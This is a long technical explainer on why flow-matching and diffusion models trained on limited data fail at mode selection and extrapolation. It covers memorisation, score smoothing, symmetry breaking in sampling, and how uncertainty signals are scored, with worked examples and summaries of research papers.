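# Mode selection and extrapolation: why generative models trained on limited data fail, and which uncertainty signals detect it

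## How generative models are trained and sampled

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and produces new ones of the same kind, such as photographs, protein structures, weather maps, or the next second of a robot arm's movement. There is usually no single best output; many different pictures would satisfy a request for a picture of a dog. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025) describes this variety with a probability distribution over all possible images, called the data distribution, which is higher for images that look more like dogs. Generating an image means drawing a random sample from that distribution. Developers don't have the distribution itself, only a finite training set, and the smaller that set is, the less accurately it represents the distribution.

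Generative models trained on limited data tend to fail in two situations: mode selection, where the model has to choose one of several distinct kinds of output, and extrapolation, where a user asks for something the training data do not cover. A failed sample often looks as finished as a good one, and checking it can be slow. According to *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026), validating a single generated candidate in materials discovery can take days of computing or weeks of laboratory time. Researchers have therefore proposed uncertainty signals, which are numbers computed alongside a sample and meant to flag likely failures. These signals are hard to interpret because a high value may mean either that several different outputs are acceptable or that the model had too little data to produce any of them reliably.

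### From noise to data

The best current image and video generators use diffusion or flow matching, two closely related methods that turn random noise into data over many small steps. One notation covers both. Write every data item as a list of numbers (for a colour image, one number per pixel and colour channel). Let x₁ be a data item and x₀ a list of the same length filled with independent Gaussian noise. For a time s between 0 and 1, mix them:

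x_s = s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₀

The mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise x₀ at s = 0 to the data item x₁ at s = 1, with constant velocity x₁ − x₀.

Flow matching trains a neural network v(x, s) to predict this velocity. Each training step picks a data item, a random time and fresh noise, forms the mixture, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖v(x_s, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes this as a simple regression objective. It is simple because training never has to simulate the path from noise to data.

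The network's input is x_s, without the x₁ and x₀ that produced it, and many different pairs produce the same x_s. Their straight lines cross there, each with its own velocity, so the training targets conflict. Squared error resolves the conflict by averaging. Let u be the average of x₁ − x₀ over all pairs that pass through the point x at time s. For any prediction v at that point,

expected squared error = ‖v − u‖² + (spread of x₁ − x₀ around u)

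The second term does not depend on v, so the best prediction is v = u. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) calls this split the Pythagorean decomposition of a squared loss around a conditional mean.

A little algebra shows where u points. Solving the mixing equation for the noise gives x₀ = (x_s − s·x₁)/(1 − s), hence x₁ − x₀ = (x₁ − x_s)/(1 − s). Averaging both sides at a fixed point x gives the formula that Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, take as their starting point:

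v(x, s) = (E[x₁ | x_s = x] − x) / (1 − s)

The term E[x₁ | x_s = x] is the posterior mean: the average of all clean data points that could have produced the present noisy point, each weighted by how probable it is given that point. The ideal velocity always points from the current position to this average, at the speed that would get there in the time remaining. (The formula refers to the true data distribution. A network that fitted it exactly for a finite training set would only reproduce that set.)

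Mirafzali and Marinescu work out the smallest interesting case, in which the data are −1 and +1, equally common. The posterior mean is tanh(s·x/(1 − s)²). Halfway through, at s = 0.5, a point at x = 0.1 came from +1 with probability 0.60 and from −1 with probability 0.40, so the posterior mean is about 0.20, which is not in the data. At s = 0.8, the same x came from +1 with probability 0.98, and the posterior mean is 0.96.

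To generate a sample, a program draws fresh noise x, starts at s = 0, and repeatedly adds h·v(x, s) to x, where h is a small time step. This is the Euler method for solving a differential equation. With the exact velocity and enough steps, the results follow the data distribution, and a run on the two-number data settles on either −1 or +1 along the way and ends there. With too few steps, a run can end at an average of different data points instead. A single step of h = 1 from pure noise gives x + (E[x₁] − x) = E[x₁], the mean of all the data, whatever the starting noise. For the two-number data this mean is 0, so every sample is wrong. Even in a long run, the last Euler step lands exactly on the posterior mean, but this does no harm if only one data point or one tight cluster is still plausible by then.

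### The same model in diffusion notation

Papers on diffusion usually write the noisy point as clean data plus noise of size σ. Dividing the mixture by s gives this form:

x_s / s = x₁ + σ·x₀, with σ = (1 − s)/s

Setting s = 0.1 gives σ = 9, s = 0.5 gives σ = 1, and s = 0.9 gives σ ≈ 0.11. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) uses the same conversion to treat flow matching as a special case of EDM, a common formulation of diffusion. Dividing by s loses no information, so the posterior mean is the same in both notations. A network trained in one notation also works in the other once its input is scaled correctly, as *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) points out for any path of this type. If a diffusion model weights data by α and noise by β instead of s and 1 − s, then σ = β/α.

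Some diffusion networks predict the clean data, others the noise, and others the score. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, which points in the direction in which that density increases fastest. All three predictions are linear combinations of the posterior mean m and the current point x.

| Network's prediction | Ideal value at point x and time s |
|---|---|
| Clean data | m |
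| Velocity | (m − x)/(1 − s) |
| Noise | (x − s·m)/(1 − s) |
| Score | (s·m − x)/(1 − s)² |

The score row comes from rearranging Tweedie's formula, an old statistical result. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in both notations. In the σ notation, posterior mean = noisy point + σ² × score.

These equivalences are exact for ideal predictions, but trained networks make errors, so the choice of prediction target matters somewhat. The squared error in the predicted clean data equals σ² times the squared error in the predicted noise. Choosing a target therefore amounts to choosing which noise levels count most in training, as Mirafzali and Marinescu note. Converting a learned velocity into a score also requires dividing by 1 − s, which magnifies errors near the end of generation. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on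 Real Station Observations* links this magnification to samples that cluster too tightly.

Diffusion samplers often add fresh noise at every step, together with a correction that uses the score. Holderrieth and Erives show that, in theory, any amount of added noise leaves the distribution at each time s unchanged, so a developer can choose the amount after training. The choice does matter for tracing a bad sample, because the starting noise fully determines the sample only if no noise is added later.

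Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and language models work differently. GANs belong to the older kind of model, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as mapping noise to data directly. GANs learn from a second network trained to tell generated samples from real ones. Language models treat text as a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). They compute a probability for every possible next token and draw one at a time, so there is no average between two outputs for them to move towards.

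### Conditions, modes and the edge of the data

Users usually specify what to generate through an input called a condition, such as a label, a prompt, a camera image or today's weather. The velocity formula stays the same, except that the posterior mean averages only over data that fit both the noisy point and the condition.

When a model is trained with conditions, it has fewer examples of each condition than the size of the training set suggests. Ten thousand images with ten labels give an average of a thousand images per label. Ten thousand robot movements, each paired with a camera image, give about one movement per condition, because no two camera images are quite alike. The network must rely on similar images to infer which other movements would have been right for a given image.

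A mode is a region of high probability in the data distribution, separated from other such regions by regions of low probability. For example, if a town's office workers recorded when they ate their main meals, the times would form two modes, around 12:30 and 19:00, with few in between. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs it can produce. For an ordinary die, the support is the numbers one to six, so seven lies outside it. For images, the edge of the support is blurred because the density fades gradually, so in practice researchers treat regions of negligible probability as outside it.

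Mode selection is the step in generation that determines which mode a sample ends up in. While two modes are still plausible, the velocity formula points toward an average of them, which may fit neither.

Extrapolation is generation for outputs, conditions or combinations that the training data do not cover. An engineer who has forty years of river records and needs to picture a thousand-year flood is extrapolating in the output. If the river has no gauge, the engineer is extrapolating to a new condition. A painter who has practised red apples and green pears extrapolates to a new combination when painting a red pear. The term needs defining because, as *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) remarks, the normal definitions of extrapolation do not apply directly to generative networks. That paper is concerned with statistical accuracy and uses the term for drawing more samples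 than the training set contains, in an attempt to obtain finer detail than the data resolve. This usage is reasonable but leaves out unfamiliar conditions.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A sensible forecaster might give heads a probability of one half both for a coin that has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. More tosses would hardly change the forecast for the first coin but could change it a lot for the second.

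The first coin is a case of ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data because several outputs are valid. The second is largely a case of ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) calls this split typical in deep learning. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inherent noise in the data. The word "noise" can be slightly misleading for a generative model, since much of it is legitimate variety that the model should reproduce.

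Rao and colleagues give examples from π0.5, a model that generates movements for a robot arm. While the arm approaches a mug, the next movement is clear, and repeated samples are nearly identical. At the moment of contact, the gripper could reasonably close now or slightly later, and the samples split into groups. After an unexpected collision, the arm may be in a state unlike any in the training data. A condition can be familiar or unfamiliar, and it can have one valid output or several, which gives four cases. The details in the bottom row are invented for illustration.

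| | One valid output | Several valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar condition | Little uncertainty: the arm approaches the mug | Ambiguity: the gripper touches the mug and may close now or a moment later |
| Unfamiliar condition | Ignorance: a collision has knocked the arm aside, and only one way back is clear | Both: the same collision, with a clear way back on either side |

Ignorance is a reason to stop, call a human operator, or collect more demonstrations. Ambiguity requires none of these, provided that the model commits to one valid movement instead of blending two. Every grasp involves some ambiguity, so a robot that stopped whenever it occurred would stop at every grasp. The spread of repeated samples does not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. In Rao and colleagues' plots, the samples spread out at contact and also, more chaotically, in unfamiliar states. A small spread does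 not rule out ignorance either, because the training objective does not prevent a model from producing the same wrong movement every time in a state that its data never covered.

Unfamiliar observations do not always lead to failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) associates failed tasks with consecutive unfamiliar observations together with highly uncertain action distributions. Its warning system therefore computes one score for the observations and another for the actions.

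### Scoring a warning signal

Researchers mostly compare signals by AUROC and AUPRC, which measure how well a signal separates two classes, such as bad and good samples. Suppose a model generates ten samples, two of them bad. If we rank all ten from the highest signal value to the lowest, the bad samples come first and fourth.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample ranks above a randomly chosen good one. Two bad samples and eight good ones make 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The bad sample in first place ranks above all eight good ones, and the one in fourth place ranks above six, so AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A signal that ranked at random would score 0.5.

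AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) reflects how many false alarms come with each bad sample found. One common way to compute it is to find the share of bad samples among all samples down to each bad sample's rank, then average these shares. If a set of ten samples has two bad ones, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which gives an AUPRC of 0.75. Chance level is the share of bad samples in the whole set, here 0.2.

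AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when failures are rare. Suppose each good sample is replaced by ten with the same signal value, giving 80 good samples and still two bad ones. AUROC stays at 0.875. But twenty good samples now rank above the second bad one, so the share of bad samples down to that point falls to 2/22, and AUPRC drops to about 0.55, against a chance level of 0.024. An AUPRC therefore means little unless the share of bad cases is reported with it.

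Both numbers also depend on what the experimenter labels as positive. If the positives are failed samples, a signal can reach a high AUROC by responding to ambiguity, ignorance or any mixture of the two that correlates with failure in that test. To find out which one it measures, an experiment needs both familiar conditions with several valid outputs and unfamiliar conditions with only one.

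## What a small training set leaves undetermined

Suppose a training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1. They could be readings from a dial that can stop anywhere in between, or from a switch with only two positions. A new sample of 0 would be valid for the dial but impossible for the switch. Two readings are too few to show which device produced them, so what a model generates between −1 and +1 depends on its design and training as well as on the data. A few dozen more readings would probably show which it was, so the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The same problem arises with images and robot movements wherever the training examples lie far apart.

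### The exact optimum for N examples

The training objective does have a definite optimum for a finite training set, though not a useful one. Call the examples y₁, …, y_N. If a noisy point x at time s came from y_i, it equals s·y_i plus Gaussian noise of size 1 − s, so its density is proportional to exp(−‖x − s·y_i‖²/(2(1 − s)²)). All examples are equally likely beforehand, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that x came from y_i:

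w_i = exp(−‖x − s·y_i‖²/(2(1 − s)²)) / Σ_j exp(−‖x − s·y_j‖²/(2(1 − s)²))

The posterior mean is the average of the examples with these weights, w₁·y₁ + … + w_N·y_N, and the ideal velocity points towards it as before.

As s approaches 1, the divisor 2(1 − s)² approaches zero and magnifies every difference in distance. The nearest example ends up with all the weight, and the velocity carries the point to it. Following the exact velocity can therefore produce only training examples, as Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues point out in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025). *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?* (2024) contains a formal proof, which excludes exceptional starting points from which two examples stay equally near. With −1 and +1, the only such starting point is 0. *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching* (2026) reports that this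 also happens in practice, producing near-exact copies of the training data.

For images, a single example takes over early in generation. Suppose x really came from y₁, and let y₂ be another example at distance D from it. Substituting x = s·y₁ + (1 − s)·x₀ into the weights gives

ln(w₁/w₂) = k²/2 + k·z, with k = s·D/(1 − s)

where z is a standard Gaussian number that depends on the noise. If the data are single numbers and the two examples differ by 0.5, then at s = 0.2 the typical odds in favour of y₁ are almost even. Now take two colour images of 32 × 32 pixels that differ by 0.5 in each of their 3,072 values. Their distance D is 27.7, k is 6.9, and the typical odds are e²⁴, or about 26 billion to one. This fits what Bertrand and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. With 50,000 training images, the exact velocity pointed almost straight at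 one of them before s = 0.2.

Anything new must therefore come from the network's failure to fit this optimum. To observe this failure, Bertrand and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 images, the network closely matched the exact velocity and generated copies of them. The fit worsened as the set grew, and from about 3,000 images on, the samples clearly differed from their nearest training images.

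The misfit was largest around s = 0.15 and close to s = 1. To find out which errors mattered, the same researchers generated images by following the exact velocity up to a chosen time and then the network's velocity. Switching at 0.2 or earlier produced images as new as the network's own, while switching at 0.4 or later produced almost the same copy as the exact velocity would have. Errors near the end of generation therefore contribute very little to novelty.

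### How a smoothed score fills the gaps

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) derives the effect of a plausible misfit when the data are −1 and +1. The analysis uses the σ notation, where the score follows directly from the posterior mean. At low noise, the exact posterior mean is close to −1 for every negative x and close to +1 for every positive x, with a jump at 0.

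Small networks trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, did not reproduce the jump. They learned a ramp instead, which the following rule approximates well:

- if x is below −(1 − δ), the predicted clean value is −1
- if x is above 1 − δ, the predicted clean value is +1
- in between, the predicted clean value is x/(1 − δ)

A stronger penalty gave a smaller δ and so a wider ramp. The ramp adds little to the training error because, at low noise, nearly all noisy training points lie close to −1 or +1. Chen proves that, if δ shrinks in proportion to σ, the ramp is nearly the smoothest function that keeps the training error below a given small bound. "Smoothest" here means having the least total curvature, ∫|f″(x)|dx, which earlier work had tied to weight decay in two-layer networks.

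The ramp changes where samples end up. If δ = σ, then at σ = 0.4 a point at x = 0.3 lies on the ramp, and its predicted clean value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. As the noise falls, the prediction stays at 0.5 and the point drifts to it, so the run ends at a value that is not in the training set. A point at x = 0.7 lies outside the ramp and ends at +1. With the exact score, both points would have ended at +1. Over many runs, the smoothed score yields some exact copies of training points and a continuous spread of new values between them.

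In more than one dimension, smoothing acts mainly along the data. In a plane, for example, the exact score perpendicular to the line through the two examples is already linear in the distance from that line, so smoothing leaves it unchanged. Samples still fall onto the line, and only their position along it changes. Stopping the exact process early would instead produce training examples with leftover noise in every direction.

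When Chen placed training points evenly on a circle, the generated samples fell along nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon. If the sides were perfectly straight and the radius 1, the middle of each side would lie 0.29 inside the circle with 4 training points and 0.02 inside with 16. A sparse training set therefore reduces accuracy even where the gaps between points contain valid data. Networks trained without weight decay filled in the gaps the same way, including on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. The proofs cover only evenly spaced points on a line, and the link to network training rests on two-layer networks, which are far simpler than image generators.

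Chen's smoothing acts at low noise, whereas Bertrand and colleagues found that novelty in images is decided early in sampling. The two results are probably compatible, because the noise level matters only relative to the gaps between examples. At s = 0.4, σ is 1.5, which is small compared with the distance of 27.7 between the two images above.

### When the filled gap should have stayed empty

The learned ramp is the same whether the underlying quantity is continuous or discrete. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) in effect tests the discrete case, using data in three narrow clusters around 1, 1.5 and 2 with practically nothing in between. A stronger penalty on the weights and a smaller training set each made the learned score smoother and increased the number of samples that fell between clusters. On photographs of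 hands, the number of hallucinations also rose with the error in the score, though the relation was loose (R² = 0.44).

According to *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), interpolated samples are more likely to stay valid when the data distribution is connected. A small sample may not reveal whether the true distribution is connected. A developer who sees two clusters of examples cannot always tell whether they are separate modes or two densely sampled parts of one continuous range.

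Some researchers smooth the score on purpose. In a small example from *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), samples sit close to the training points when there is little smoothing, but more smoothing spreads them along the surface on which the data lie, into stretches without training points. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), smoothing reduced the number of near-copies among 1,000 generated images from 128 to as few as 4. The images that were not near-copies usually lay between several training images in pixel space, and the count of near-copies does not measure how many of those images are valid.

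Bhosale and colleagues took the opposite approach and penalised smoothness during training, which lowered hallucinations by up to about 25%. They also defined three kinds of sample that together cover every case:

- hallucinated: the true density is negligible
- memorised: the sample is valid and lies within a set distance of a training example
- generalised: the sample is valid and lies further away

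If hallucinations decrease, one of the other two kinds must increase. A lower hallucination rate may therefore mean better new samples or more copies, so a developer needs to measure both.

### From copies to new samples

As training sets grow, the share of copies often falls sharply over a narrow range of sizes. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on simulated maps of hydrogen gas in the universe. They counted a generated map as copied if it resembled some training map more closely than 95% of the training maps resembled their own nearest neighbours, and as novel otherwise. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 maps, the share of novel maps rose from 0.338 to 1 for a mid-sized network and from 0.174 to 0.836 for a larger one.

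A high share of novel maps does not show that the maps are correct, since pure noise would also score 1. Pan and Kern therefore tested whether generated maps carried correct physical information. They requested 64 maps for each of 32 values of the cosmic matter density that the model had not seen, and estimated the density from each map with a separate network. They then checked whether the middle 68% of the estimates contained the requested value. This was true for 27 of the 32 values when they used real simulations.

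| Training maps | Requested density inside the 68% interval (of 32) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 15 |
| 4,096 | 25 |
| 32,768 | 24 |

With 1,024 training maps, the model no longer produced copies, but its maps still lacked about a third of the large-scale structure, measured as power.

The model trained on 64 maps gave an almost unbiased average estimate, but its repeated samples for one request were near-copies of the same training map, so its intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow. Anyone who used the spread of the samples to measure uncertainty would have trusted this model most, although it had the least data.

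Networks at a stage between copying and generalising also produce samples that are neither copies nor freely varying. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) named these samples spurious states in *Memorization to Generalization*, after a phenomenon in associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recall them from partial cues. When an associative memory holds too many patterns, it can settle into patterns that were never stored.

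The thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) compares models trained on 38 different amounts of data from each of four image collections. For each model, the researchers generated four times as many images as it had trained on and looked for near-duplicates. A memorised image has a near-duplicate in the training set. A spurious image has one only among the other generated images. A generalised image has none in either set. In all four collections, the share of spurious images peaked at the transition from memorisation to generalisation.

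In one example, a model trained on clothing pictures that included many shirts with two sleeves and many with none repeatedly generated the same shirt with one sleeve. A simpler example used training points on a circle. With 2 points the model reproduced them, with 9 it began to favour fixed positions that were not in the data, and with 1,000 its samples covered the circle.

The one-sleeved shirt shows that a model can return the same unsupported output from different starting noise without copying a training image. Pham does not claim that spurious images cause generalisation, or that they are always blends of training images. Searching for duplicates is practical only for fairly small collections, and for Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, Pham examines just a few hand-picked candidates in the thesis.

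### Training time and model size

Whether a model copies its training images depends on how long it trains as well as on how many images it has. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey portraits of celebrities. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image. By that rule, a model with 1,024 images would generate good new images from about step 100,000 to step 307,000. With 128 images, copying would start near step 38,000, before the images are good.

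Bonnaire and colleagues found that models with more training data began copying later, even when every model had seen each of its images equally often. They used the whole training set at every step, so exposure per image was the same for all models after a given number of steps. Seeing each image more often therefore does not alone explain why models with small training sets copy sooner. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the time to good images and the time to copying.

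Larger networks therefore need more data to avoid copying within a fixed number of training steps. Pham's experiments and the cosmology results follow the same pattern. Pan and Kern trained every model for 200,000 steps, and they note that where their transition occurs depends partly on this choice, so 1,024 maps is not a general threshold for enough data.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the training time before a model starts copying grows linearly with the number of training images. They used 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger networks started copying sooner, but before that point they matched the real images better. Using a smaller network to prevent copying can therefore reduce image quality, while stopping training before copying starts may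 not.

The right moment to stop training is hard to find. Marion and Wu tracked two common measures of image quality, which compare generated images with real ones statistically. The values were nearly the same whether the real images came from the training set or an unseen test set, even as the model went from generating new images to copying training images. A gap between the model's denoising error on training images and on test images does reveal when copying begins, but that error is a poor guide to how the generated images look.

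### Explanations for novelty

One proposed explanation for why these models generate new images is that their training targets x₁ − x₀ are noisy, matching the exact velocity only on average. Bertrand and colleagues tested this by training networks on the exact averaged velocity for the finite training set. These networks generated new images about as well as ordinary networks, and sometimes better, so noisy targets are not the main cause. This result is consistent with the weights derived above, because for images a single training example dominates so early that the targets have little noise for most of the run.

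Smoothness and early stopping are compatible explanations, though they are sometimes presented as rivals. Bonnaire and colleagues describe the exact score as having a slowly varying part, which is close to the score of the true distribution, and a rapidly varying part, which is specific to the training set. Networks tend to learn the slowly varying part first, so a network whose training stops in time has a smooth score. For a simplified network that can be solved mathematically, the researchers derived two learning times, and only the later one grows with the amount of data. Chen's analysis describes what a smooth score does during generation. The direct evidence for smoothness comes from the experiments in which researchers deliberately changed it and the samples changed accordingly.

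Limited capacity must also matter at some point. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, beyond a certain amount of data, a given network cannot represent the exact score however long it trains. But Marion and Wu argue that standard image networks have enough capacity to memorise their data, and that early stopping and the linear growth of copying time largely explain why big models rarely do. They think the more important open question is what those networks learn before copying would begin.

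Architecture may be part of the answer. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies a model that applies Bayes' rule to the training set, as the exact optimum does, but estimates each pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a small patch around it. The theory predicts copying when the information in that part exceeds ln N, the natural logarithm of the number of training examples, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 images.

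The two-image example shows why the restriction helps. A patch of 5 × 5 colour pixels contains 75 numbers instead of 3,072. With the same difference of 0.5 per number, the typical odds in favour of the true source at s = 0.2 are about 1.8 to one, down from 26 billion to one. Many training images then contribute to each patch, and different patches can be based on different images, so the whole image can be new.

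Hunt and colleagues compared each image this theory predicts with the one a real network generates from the same noise. Agreement was high early in training, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, and declined slowly after 10 to 30 passes through the data. The theory improves on a general appeal to smoothness because it predicts individual images.

In the same study, two networks trained on separate halves of an image collection, with no images in common, produced nearly identical images from the same noise early in training. Copying therefore cannot explain the agreement. The shared image may still be invalid, because networks with similar restrictions can make the same error where the training data do not determine the answer.

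## How a sample commits to one mode

A generation run commits to one mode at some point between the starting noise and the finished sample. When the data consist of two equally common values, −1 and +1, a few formulas describe the whole process.

### The two-point example

At time s, Bayes' rule puts the odds that a noisy point x came from +1 rather than −1 at exp(2s·x/(1 − s)²) to one. This leads to the posterior mean given earlier and to a simple variance:

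posterior mean m = tanh(s·x/(1 − s)²)

posterior variance = 1 − m²

The variance formula is this simple because both data values square to 1. At the midpoint, x = 0, the variance is 1 at every s because both values are equally likely. It approaches 0 wherever one value becomes nearly certain. The table gives the posterior mean for three positions (changing the sign of x changes only the sign of the mean).

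| Position x | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small early differences can decide the outcome, even though the position at s = 0.2 is weak evidence of the origin. Two runs without added noise that start at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 are at 0.08 and −0.08 at s = 0.5, slightly closer together than at the start. By s = 0.8 they are at 0.52 and −0.52, and they end at +1 and −1.

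In the σ notation, z = x/s and σ = (1 − s)/s, so the data stay at −1 and +1 while the noise shrinks, and m = tanh(z/σ²). Near the midpoint, m is about z/σ², and the run moves z towards m. While σ is above 1, m is closer to 0 than z is, so points drift back to the midpoint. Once σ falls below 1, m is further from 0 than z is, so points move away. This is why the midpoint becomes unstable at σ = 1, which is s = 0.5.

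At the same moment, the density of noisy points changes from one peak in the middle to two. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) derives the general condition for this split when the two modes are equally common. If both modes are very narrow and lie at a distance a from the midpoint, the density splits at σ = a. The two images in the earlier example are 27.7 apart, so a is 13.9 and the density splits at about s = 0.07.

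### Symmetry breaking and critical times

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) describes this change using the physics concept in its title. Swapping −1 and +1 leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the starting noise is not biased towards either value. Yet every finished sample is one or the other, so the symmetry is visible only across many samples. Similarly, no direction is special in hot iron, but as the iron cools it becomes magnetised in one.

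In Raya and Ambrogioni's analysis, random fluctuations matter most around the critical time. In the two-point example, suppose the sampler adds fresh noise at every step and a disturbance pushes every noisy point 0.1 to the left at a single moment. A push at s = 0.2 lowers the share of runs that end at +1 by about 1.5 percentage points, because later noise largely erases its effect. A push at s = 0.5 lowers the share by about 4.5 points. At s = 0.8 the drop is only about 0.02 points, because hardly any runs are still close enough to the midpoint to cross it.

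When the sampler adds fresh noise, however, the sample commits gradually rather than switching abruptly at s = 0.5. x already has its final sign in 60% of runs at s = 0.2, 84% at s = 0.5 and 98% at s = 0.67. *Adaptive Path Integral Diffusion* (2025) likewise reports a gradual change in low dimensions rather than a true phase transition. Without added noise, the sign of the starting point fixes the outcome, so the time of commitment depends on the sampler. The point of instability also depends on the sampler. For Raya and Ambrogioni's noise-adding sampler, the midpoint becomes unstable at σ ≈ 1.19, or s ≈ 0.46.

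*Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) points out that the critical time can be defined as either the time when a run commits to a class or the time when new peaks appear in the density. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) places commitment at the point where the average evidence for the true class becomes comparable to its random fluctuations. In the two-point example, the log-odds for the true value have mean 2k² and standard deviation 2k, where k = s/(1 − s). These are equal at s = 0.5, which is also when the density splits into two peaks.

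They can differ when one mode is more common. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) calculates that if 80% of the data are at +1, the single peak drifts towards +1, and a separate peak appears near −0.74 only at σ ≈ 0.67, or s ≈ 0.60. An exact model still sends 20% of its runs to −1, so the late appearance of a peak does not mean that the model undersamples that mode.

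### When trained networks commit

Raya and Ambrogioni looked for a critical time in models trained on five image collections. They skipped the early part of generation by starting from pure noise at a later time than usual. If early generation only pulls samples back towards a central point, skipping it should barely affect image quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. In all five collections, FID stayed roughly constant as they delayed the start, then worsened sharply past a certain time.

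This evidence is indirect, because a late start also gives the network noise with the wrong distribution. Raya and Ambrogioni reduced that mismatch by drawing the starting point from a Gaussian fitted to noisy training images. For small celebrity portraits and a sampler with only five steps, FID fell from 48.4 to 31.2. Portraits from another five-step sampler also showed more racial variety, as measured by an automatic classifier. That sampler had produced too many white faces from the usual starting time. A sampler with few steps can easily take too few of them near the critical time, and the late start concentrates them there.

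The same researchers found that the model's density split between pairs of generated images noticeably later than the quality threshold. With real images, a sample therefore seems to commit to a mode in several steps.

Khilar measured directly when samples commit. While an EDM model of CIFAR-10 generated 320 images, Khilar paused each one at 12 noise levels and restarted generation 12 times from each level, for 46,080 restarts in total. An outcome counted as settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original result, at that noise level and all lower ones. Whether the image would show a vehicle or an animal was settled at a median σ of 2.4 (about s = 0.29), and the exact class at a median of 1.1 (about s = 0.48).

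Restarting takes a lot of computation, so Khilar also tried a faster method that looks for the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two groups. It ranked pairs of classes in a similar order to the restarts, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. But the times it gave were unreliable, because rescaling the classifier's scores changed them by a median factor of 4.5.

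Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, examined the instability inside a small network for clothing images and inside EDM2, a large model of the ImageNet photograph collection. In both, the pull that suppresses broad patterns weakened markedly around the time when structure appeared. This fits Khilar's finding that coarse questions come first. A broad pattern also requires distant parts of the image to be consistent. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the window in which interventions can change the class nearly coincides with the time when regions can no longer be denoised from their surroundings alone.

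Ambrogioni then applied a short pulse of guidance, which pushes a sample towards the requested class, in EDM2. For almost all of the ten classes, images matched their class better with a pulse at the estimated critical noise level than with an equally strong pulse at a random level. The random levels were drawn uniformly over σ, which probably favours high noise, where little is decided. The test therefore supports a special role for the critical window but does not show that it is the best time to intervene.

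### Why the field is hardest to learn near the decision

At low noise, the exact posterior mean changes very quickly between modes. In the two-point example, its slope at the midpoint is 1/σ². At σ = 1/3, or s = 0.75, the slope is 9, and the posterior mean rises from −0.76 to +0.76 as z goes from −0.11 to +0.11. Outside this narrow layer, the posterior mean is nearly flat.

Sarkar proves that the same shape appears between any two competing modes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the parts of the noisy density that come from each mode, and let φ = ln(p₁/p₂). Then

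score = average of the two modes' own scores + ½·tanh(φ/2)·∇φ

The last term changes sign where the modes are equally likely. For narrow modes at distance a from the midpoint, this change happens in a layer about σ²/a wide, where the score's slope is steeper than elsewhere by a factor of about a²/σ².

In the two-point example, the posterior variance equals σ² times the slope of the posterior mean, so ambiguity is large where the field is steep. This is a special case of a formula for the posterior covariance in any number of dimensions. *Training-Free Refinement of Flow Matching with Divergence-based Sampling* (Cha, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that more training does not remove this ambiguity.

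A network can fit this layer poorly with little effect on its training loss, because at σ = 1/3 only about 0.3% of noisy training points fall inside it. Penalties on large weights also favour a gentler slope, as in Chen's ramp.

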